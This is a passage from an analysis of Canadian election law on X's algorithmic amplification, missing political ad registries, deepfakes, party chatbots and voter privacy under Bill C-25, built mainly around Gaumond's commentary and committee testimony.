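Gaumond said it was a grey area whether Musk could do for Poilievre what he had done for Alice Weidel in Germany. For the live conversation, she pointed to section 330, which prohibits using a broadcasting station outside Canada to influence how people vote. Parliament had recently amended the Broadcasting Act to deal with online content, and how the Act applied to digital services was still unsettled. A prosecutor could therefore argue that a livestream on X counts as a foreign broadcast.

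Gaumond treats this argument briefly, but the undue-influence offence depends on it. The exception for interviews applies only if the transmission doesn't breach section 330. If a livestream falls outside section 330, Musk may host it however much it costs. If he wilfully breaches section 330, he commits an offence to influence voters, which is one of the definitions of undue influence.

A prosecutor would face two difficulties. X is not a broadcasting station in the ordinary sense, and courts tend to read criminal prohibitions narrowly. The Government of Canada's 2019 text of section 330 also exempts broadcasts whose signals "originated in Canada". If Poilievre joined from Ottawa and Musk from Texas, the two sides could dispute where the signal originated.

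### Algorithmic amplification

Gaumond thought it would be harder to treat the recommender system as undue influence. In her opinion piece, she wrote that the case would need creative lawyering and a great deal of evidence. In the April interview with CBA National, she went further, arguing that Musk "clearly has invested money in tweaking his algorithms". But she accepted that it would be difficult to prove he had paid to promote some content over the rest, and that X would invoke commercial secrets to resist an investigation.

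To prove the offence, a prosecutor would have to show that Musk knowingly incurred an expense during the campaign to directly promote a particular party, leader or candidate. Paying engineers to maintain a ranking system doesn't meet that test, but an instruction to boost Poilievre's posts might, if someone found one. Even then, Musk's lawyers could argue that X was transmitting political commentary through electronic media, which the statute allows regardless of how much it costs.

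The best Canadian evidence of amplification comes from the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Like it or Not* (2025). The researchers added up the likes, shares and comments on federal politicians' posts on five platforms from January 2022 to November 2024. On X, average monthly engagement with Conservative politicians rose by 52% after Musk bought the platform on 27 October 2022, while engagement with Liberals fell by 15%.

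The researchers tested two explanations other than amplification by X. The first was that the Conservatives had become more popular, which should also have raised their engagement on Instagram, but it showed no similar increase there after the takeover. The second was that Conservatives had started using X more. In monthly surveys from April to December 2024, Conservative supporters' use of X for politics stayed level, while about a sixth of the Liberal and New Democratic users stopped using it for politics. The Media Ecosystem Observatory concluded that X was amplifying Conservative voices, and that departing users could explain the Liberal decline.

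These tests make popularity a less likely explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of the ranking software. The surveys began about eighteen months after Musk took over, so they can't show who joined or left in the first year. Musk also reinstated banned accounts, cut moderation and introduced paid verification, and any of these could have raised Conservative engagement. Fake accounts may also have added to it. DFRLab later found suspected bots on X that mostly promoted right-wing causes.

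CBA National also raised the possibility that X's system favours Conservatives without anyone having set it to, because X automatically promotes Musk's own posts and Conservative users may interact with him more than others do. That would still affect what voters see, but it would be a poor basis for a charge that requires someone to have knowingly incurred an expense to promote a party.

Errol Mendes, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, would deal with the evidence problem through regulation. He told CBA National that he preferred the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to report on their algorithms and submit to audits, with fines of up to 6% of annual revenue. Canada's proposed Online Harms Act had failed to pass, and he thought its duties were too weak anyway. An audit could reveal whether X gives one party's posts extra weight, which no outside study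 of likes and shares can do. Parliament would still have to decide whether such favouritism should be illegal, since newspapers may openly favour a party.

Researchers have little data in the meantime. After bots promoted a Conservative event in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, in 2024, four local MPs wrote to Musk to ask about the scale of the problem. Bridgman said they received no answer. Gaumond raised the issue of researchers' access to platform data again before the House committee in 2026.

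### The missing registry

Gaumond called the registry Musk's "Achilles heel". Failing to publish one is a strict liability offence, so a prosecutor doesn't need to prove intent. She wrote that once the election began, Canada could fine X, or even Musk, $2,000 every time someone paid to share political content on the platform.

Gaumond was right that the offence is one of strict liability, as the Government of Canada's current text confirms. But she overstated what that means when she wrote that the absence of a registry is sufficient for a conviction. In Canadian law, a defendant can avoid conviction for a strict liability offence by showing that it took reasonable care. A platform that banned political ads and made a serious effort to catch them might have this defence.

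Gaumond's figure also needs correcting. In the Government of Canada's 2025 version of section 500, $2,000 is the maximum fine for the strict liability offence, and a court may add up to three months in prison. The section doesn't set a fine per ad. A prosecutor could try to bring a separate charge for each missing ad, but the duty is to publish a registry, so a judge might well treat the failure as one offence. Gaumond didn't mention the more serious offence of *knowingly* failing to publish a registry, for which a platform owner or operator faces a fine of up to $50,000. Even that is tiny for a company of X's size. Musk would be personally liable only if a court regarded him, and not just his company, as the "owner or operator".

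It is also unclear whether X had to keep a registry at all. Gaumond said in evidence that users often saw sponsored posts from right-wing influencers and lobby groups. A platform must keep a registry only if it sells advertising space to the political buyers listed in the statute, and an influencer is one of those buyers only if they have to register as a third party.

X's own records don't make clear whether it was still selling political ads in Canada by the campaign. Its log of changes to its ad rules shows that it allowed "political content ads" there again in June 2023, after a worldwide ban that began in November 2019. But X's *Political content*, an undated policy that includes a change from March 2025, doesn't list Canada among the countries where it permits political ads. The log doesn't record when Canada came off the list. If X had stopped selling these ads by the campaign, a prosecutor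 would need to find one from a listed buyer that ran despite X's rules.

### Are blue checkmarks advertising?

In April 2025 Gaumond suggested another way to apply the advertising rules. Premium subscribers to X get a blue checkmark and more visibility for their posts and replies. Because these users pay for reach, she argued, their political posts fit the Canada Elections Act's definition of political advertising. She thought this would be easier to establish than a case about Musk's algorithms.

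It would not require seeing the ranking code, because X openly sells the extra visibility. The objection is that subscribers don't pay to place any particular post. The law firm Cassels summarizes Elections Canada guidance as saying that content users post for free on social media is not regulated advertising. A premium user's post is hard to classify under that guidance, because posting it is free but the paid subscription helps it reach more people.

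Gaumond's reading would have odd results for ordinary people, since a subscriber who pays for longer posts and then recommends a candidate would become an election advertiser. It works better for parties and candidates, whose ads already belong in a registry. If a candidate's premium subscription counts as advertising space, X would have to publish that candidate's promoted posts in a registry even if it refused all conventional political ads. No court seems to have considered this question.

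### After the 2025 election

Angus had sent his letter to the Chief Electoral Officer, not to the elections commissioner, who would have to investigate. The commissioner's office rarely discusses individual complaints. When Angus complained about the Kirkland Lake bots, the office confirmed receiving the complaint but cited confidentiality in declining to say more, according to CTV News' *NDP calls for an investigation into bot posts about Poilievre rally*.

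The commissioner, Caroline Simard, received more than 16,000 complaints about the 2025 campaign, about seven times as many as in earlier elections. Global News' *No evidence 2025 election affected by foreign interference* reports her preliminary finding of no evidence that foreign interference or disinformation had affected the result. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election* (2025) also concluded that the outcome was sound, although Conservative voices dominated X and some Liberals had moved to the rival platform Bluesky.

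Neither finding settles whether X broke the registry rule, which applies regardless of any effect on votes. The Commissioner of Canada Elections promised to publish formal enforcement measures from the election but warned that complex cases could take longer. No charge or fine against X or Musk appears to have been made public since. X doesn't seem to have created a Canadian registry, and DFRLab found its general ad repository "entirely unreliable" during the campaign.

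Parliament did not change the registry rules when it next amended the Act. DAAC's *Understanding Bill C-25*, a guide from the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, describes platforms' existing obligations as unchanged. The maximum fine for failing to publish a registry is still $2,000 when there is no proof of intent.

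## Deepfakes, chatbots and voter data: Bill C-25

In her 2021 interview with the Canadian Bar Association, Gaumond recommended being vigilant about deepfakes without panicking. She was interested in the European Union's plan to require labels on deepfakes, which would restrict expression less than a ban because a labelled video can stay online. During the 2025 campaign, she predicted that Canada's election would be resilient.

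The elections commissioner's preliminary findings and the studies published after the vote support that prediction. A December 2025 study classified 5.86% of election images as deepfakes, but that figure doesn't measure how many people saw them, and it counts a harmless joke the same as a forged confession. Deepfakes were easy to find on some platforms. BetaKit's *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures* describes Facebook as overrun with deepfakes of Mark Carney, including one in which he appears to call for a ban on cars.

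On 26 May 2026, Gaumond told the House committee studying Bill C-25 that Canada's legal framework was robust and had protected the integrity of elections so far. The trust in news and milder polarization she had cited in 2020 may also have helped, so it is hard to know how much the law contributed. She called the bill good but imperfect, and most of her criticisms concerned what it left out.

### The deepfake offence

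The government introduced the bill on 26 March 2026, and it received royal assent on 18 June as the Strong and Free Elections Act. The old impersonation offence applied to people who falsely claimed to be a candidate or an election official, or who had someone else do so. BetaKit explains that this left a loophole, because someone who makes a fake video of a party leader isn't claiming to be that leader.

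The new section 480.1, in the Government of Canada's current text, makes it an offence to create or distribute any of the following with intent to mislead:

- an image that is likely to be mistaken for an image of a protected person
- an imitation of the person's voice that is likely to be mistaken for the real one
- an audio recording that "falsely represents anything said" by the person.

It protects party leaders, candidates, people seeking a nomination or the leadership of a party, election officials, and anyone authorized to act for a party.

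A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the accused wanted to affect an election, and the offence applies all year. A scammer who uses a deepfake of Carney to sell cryptocurrency could therefore commit it without caring about politics. The section also applies outside Canada, although bringing a foreign scammer to court would be difficult. Obvia had recommended a broader ban on misleading AI-generated content, but only for campaigns. Section 480.1 doesn't cover a fake video of a news anchor announcing that a candidate has withdrawn unless it also imitates someone on the list.

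The accused has a defence if they establish that the material was "manifestly" parody or satire. The English version of the bill originally left audio recordings out of this defence. Michael Cooper, a Conservative member, proposed adding them on the recommendation of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, and the Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs agreed. Deadpan satire that fools many listeners might not be "manifestly" satire, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that its author meant to mislead them.

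Duff Conacher, co-founder of the advocacy group Democracy Watch, objected to the reliance on intent in the bill's ban on false claims about elections. He said officials had testified in 2018 that proving intent was essentially impossible. Intent should be easier to prove against someone who clones a politician's voice and posts the recording as a genuine leak. It will be much harder to prove against people who share the recording, many of whom will believe it. Section 91's ban on false statements about candidates has the same weakness.

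Gaumond thought the bill generally struck a good balance with free expression, but found one part "a bit too vague". She cited paragraph (b) of the impersonation section, but her description of it as a false representation of what someone said fits the wording on audio recordings in paragraph (d). Parliament kept that wording, which, read literally, could cover a podcast whose host deliberately misquotes a party leader, even if nobody would mistake the host for the leader.

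The same phrase is the part of the section most likely to cover cheapfakes. If someone cuts a real speech so that a politician seems to say the opposite of what they meant, the voice and pictures are still genuine. Parliament could have dealt with both problems by referring to a recording *altered* to misrepresent what a person said.

Gaumond's other reservation about the offence is unclear in the English transcript, which quotes her as saying "There is a sunset clause", meaning a provision that makes a law expire unless Parliament renews it. The Act contains no such clause, and the committee didn't remove one. She was probably recommending one, since she listed the matter as a problem and said Parliament might want to revisit the rule if AI became widespread and accepted. Gerald Chipeur, the constitutional lawyer who testified beside her, agreed that Parliament should review the law soon.

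Convicting someone after an election doesn't help voters who heard a fake recording the day before they voted. Chris Tenove, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, told the Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs that neither the Chief Electoral Officer nor the elections commissioner could order illegal impersonations to be removed promptly. British Columbia gives its election agency that power, and he wanted the commissioner to have it too.

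Parliament didn't add it. During a campaign, the commissioner can ask a court for an injunction, normally with at least 48 hours' notice, though the court can waive this in urgent cases. A judge would be slower than an official but might be better placed to handle a disputed recording, because politicians have a reason to call an embarrassing but genuine recording fake.

Bill C-25 also bans knowingly false statements about voting procedures and election results, if the speaker intends to affect or disrupt the election. Chipeur wanted to remove election results from the ban. He argued that comments made after the vote can't influence it, and that people with honest doubts about a lost ballot box might have to defend their good faith in court. A government official gave the example of a candidate who declares victory while ballots are still being counted overnight. The committee voted seven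 to four to keep the provision.

### Chatbots and AI-made ads

The deepfake offence doesn't apply to a chatbot that openly speaks for a party. Gaumond proposed disclosure rules for these chatbots, modelled on the rules for automated phone calls. A party that uses such calls must register with Canada's telecommunications regulator and provide the phone numbers it used and the recording or script. Gaumond said that a party using a chatbot to communicate with voters should at least disclose the prompts (the instructions that steer the chatbot) and a list of the voters the chatbot communicated with.

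Investigators would learn less from a chatbot's prompt than from a robocall script, because the script contains everything the voter hears, while a chatbot generates a new answer each time and may respond differently if the party changes the underlying model. They would probably need transcripts as well. But transcripts linked to a list of voters would show who had asked about abortion or immigration, and the party would hold that information under the privacy rules Gaumond considered inadequate. Parliament could reduce the risk by requiring parties to give the regulator their prompts and a sample of conversations with the names removed.

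The prompts would still be useful because they could show whether a party had told its chatbot to explain the party's policies or to find out what worries each voter and adapt the message. The second is a form of microtargeting that the existing ad registries wouldn't record, because the party isn't buying an ad from an online platform.

Gaumond's rule would cover only chatbots that parties use. Tenove was also concerned about general-purpose services such as ChatGPT. He cited a test that Demos, a British think tank, ran during the Scottish parliamentary election. In that test, 34% of chatbot responses contained factual errors, including wrong dates and invented candidates. In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority advised people against asking chatbots how to vote, because the popular ones it examined recommended certain parties far too often. These tests don't show how many voters acted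 on a bad answer. Bill C-25's new offence is unlikely to cover such answers, because it requires a person or entity that knows a statement is false and intends to affect or disrupt the election.

Tenove wanted AI companies to document and report any political advertising they sell, along with new transparency rules for their services, much as Parliament had created ad registries for social media. *Réglementer la persuasion par l'IA*, Lin's policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, considers how the Canada Elections Act applies to chatbots as a means of persuasion. Even accurate answers can be a problem, because a chatbot can favour a party by choosing which facts to mention. Rivals can't respond to a private conversation as they could to a public speech, which is probably the best argument for separate rules for chatbots.

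Gaumond also wanted parties to disclose information about ads that AI had generated or considerably altered. The Chief Electoral Officer and others had suggested labelling all synthetic content in election communications. Tenove thought labels might help but weren't essential yet. He said they would be hard to enforce and that the main problem is misleading content, however it is made. He suggested that a missing label could instead help a court decide whether someone meant to deceive.

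Gaumond's word "considerably" would need a definition. A party might use AI to remove background noise from a speech or to add a fake cheering crowd. If the rule covers both, nearly every ad may eventually carry a label, and voters will stop noticing it.

Peter Loewen, a political scientist at Cornell University, saw a more basic problem. Canadian law regulates people and organizations and limits what they spend, but someone could set up AI agents that distribute political messages at almost no cost. He warned that the existing approach would soon be "fighting last year's war". Tenove's answer was to hold the people who use such agents responsible. The deepfake offence already does this to some extent, because it covers anyone who "causes to be created" a misleading image or voice. Spending caps, however, would not restrain a campaign that costs almost nothing.

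### Influencers and platform data

Gaumond told the committee that influencers often operate outside the usual transparency rules. She suggested a specific regime for contributions offered in exchange for endorsements. Influencers would have to label paid posts and reveal any significant ties to a political entity, such as perks received.

That last part matters because a party can reward an influencer with a free trip or an exclusive interview, not only a fee. Parliament would have to decide when such a benefit counts as payment. Reporters also get exclusive interviews, and people don't regard their articles as sponsored. A disclosure rule should be easier to defend under the Charter than a ban on paid endorsements, since the influencer could still say the same thing.

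For platforms, Gaumond proposed amending section 325.1, which requires the ad registries. When a Liberal member gave her 25 seconds to suggest improvements, she asked for each entry to include an Elections Canada registration number and information about targeting and audience. She also wanted the government to develop broader transparency requirements with platforms and election researchers, then write them into law, so that researchers would get the data they need whatever the politics of "those who head up those platforms". A company that shares data voluntarily can stop after a change of owner. She pointed out that Parliament had created the registry in 2018, eight years before she spoke in 2026.

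She left the details for those discussions. The difficult ones include which researchers qualify and how to protect the users whose posts they study.

Bill C-25 did not change section 325.1, but it raised the maximum administrative penalties, which the commissioner can impose without a prosecution. The Government of Canada's text sets the general maximum at $100,000 for a corporation and applies it to the part of the Canada Elections Act that contains the registry rules. A platform with no registry therefore risks much more than the $2,000 fine that a court can impose without proof of intent.

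### Party privacy rules

Gaumond was most critical of the rules on the personal information that parties hold about voters. Parliament had changed these rules earlier in 2026 by passing Bill C-4, a law mainly about affordability. According to the Government of Canada, section 446.2 now describes them as a "national, uniform, exclusive and complete regime". "Exclusive" means that the regime exempts federal parties from provincial privacy laws. In February, after an accelerated study, a majority of the Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs had expressed serious concerns about the regime.

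Each party must publish a privacy policy in plain language, name a privacy officer and explain how it handles personal information. Bill C-25 adds to what the policy must contain. In the Government of Canada's updated text, a party has to:

- protect data with safeguards that match its sensitivity
- tell people about a breach that creates a real risk of significant harm
- ensure that anyone to whom it transfers data provides equivalent protection.

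The policy must also forbid the party from selling personal information, misleading people about why it collects it, or publishing it to cause harm. The Chief Electoral Officer now checks a new party's policy before the party can register, and existing parties had three months to submit theirs.

Gaumond supported these additions, since misuse of voter data can damage an election. But she thought a statute about elections couldn't also provide a complete privacy regime, an objection the Privacy and Access Council of Canada had already made to Bill C-4. Gaumond asked Parliament to repeal sections 446.2 to 446.4 so that provincial laws could apply until Canada had a real national framework, and to include parties when it reviewed the federal Privacy Act. She overstated slightly when she called parties the only entities in Canada without basic privacy rules, because the federal private-sector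 law covers only commercial activities and so also excludes some of the work of charities.

Philippe Dufresne, the federal Privacy Commissioner, proposed narrower changes that would have left the regime in place. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Letter to the Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs* (2026), he noted that parties still didn't have to obtain consent, limit what they collected, or let people see and correct their information, and he recommended adding those duties. He also wanted parties to report breaches to an independent body within seven days and his office to be able to work formally with the two election offices. The Act includes none of the basic duties he listed and requires parties to notify only the people affected by a breach. The BC Freedom of Information and Privacy Association's *Submission to the Standing Senate Committee on Legal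 and Constitutional Affairs* (2026) likewise acknowledged some improvements but concluded that the bill didn't achieve its aims.

Chipeur thought parties should have no privacy rules. He said that thousands of people already have copies of the voter lists and that he knew of no resulting harm. Under ordinary privacy law, a voter could tell an MP to stop calling or emailing, which he considered close to a violation of the Charter and of the idea of parliamentary government. If Parliament insisted on rules, he wanted them to be federal, with no role for the Chief Electoral Officer in approving party policies.

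His claim about harm was already out of date. In late April 2026, an Alberta separatist group published a searchable database with the names, addresses and phone numbers of 2.9 million people from the provincial voter list, according to a brief from the Canadian Bar Association. Christine Normandin, a Bloc Québécois member, told the Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs that the database had exposed the addresses of some victims of domestic violence. Chipeur called the concern about Alberta "way overblown" because names and addresses are available from many sources. But someone hiding from a violent former partner may have kept their address out of those other sources.

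His point about contact with voters is stronger, because a party needs to reach people who haven't asked to hear from it. Parliament could allow that and still require parties to secure their lists and correct mistakes.

The Alberta leak also shows a weakness in Gaumond's proposal. The province's privacy commissioner had no jurisdiction over the party that allegedly supplied the data, because Alberta's private-sector privacy law doesn't cover political parties. Repealing the federal sections might have helped voters in Quebec and British Columbia, the two provinces Gaumond called leaders, but done little for Albertans.

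She expected parties to solve this themselves by adopting the strictest provincial standard across the country. She compared this to the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European privacy rules worldwide because a single system is simpler. That might work for security and breach procedures, but it is less likely to work for data that helps parties win votes. Gaumond herself warned that, without a common minimum, a party that gained an advantage from weak privacy practices would push its rivals to copy them. Parties could face the same temptation in any province with weak rules.

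Two days after the hearing, Normandin cited Gaumond when she proposed making federal parties follow provincial privacy law. Nobody spoke against the amendment, and the committee defeated it ten to one. Another Bloc amendment, which would have let voters have their names removed from the lists for safety, failed by the same margin. The Liberals replied that people could already ask to leave the national register of electors.

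### What Parliament adopted

The committee had little time to act on Gaumond's advice. It began voting on the bill on 28 May and finished on 2 June. Its chair could also reject any amendment that went beyond the bill's scope, which would have made most of her ideas about platforms and influencers hard to adopt.

Members spent much longer on foreign money. Bill C-25 requires registered third parties to pay for regulated campaign activities with contributions from individual Canadians. A group may use its own funds instead if contributions made up no more than 10% of its revenue in the previous year. Conservatives argued that a foreign donor could give money two or three years before an election, and it would then be mixed into the group's general funds. Chipeur objected that a percentage threshold treats groups unequally, because 10% of a rich organization's revenue can be millions of dollars.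 Holly Ann Garnett, a political scientist at the Royal Military College, defended the exception because unions and companies get their money from dues and sales. The general ban on foreign funds still applies, but a government official admitted that the regime was not perfect. The committee kept the exception by a single vote.

| Gaumond's position in May 2026 | Result in the Act |
|---|---|
| Keep the new limits on parties' misuse of personal information | Adopted |
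| Repeal sections 446.2 to 446.4 | Rejected in committee, 10–1 |
| Bring federal parties under the Privacy Act | Not included |
| Disclose party chatbots' prompts and the voters they contact | Not included |
| Disclose AI-generated or considerably altered ads | Not included |
| Make influencers label sponsored content and disclose political links | Not included |
| Give researchers access to platform data | Not included |
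| Add targeting and audience details to ad registries | Not included |
| Clarify the wording on false representations of speech | Wording kept |
| Revisit the deepfake rule as technology changes | No sunset clause |
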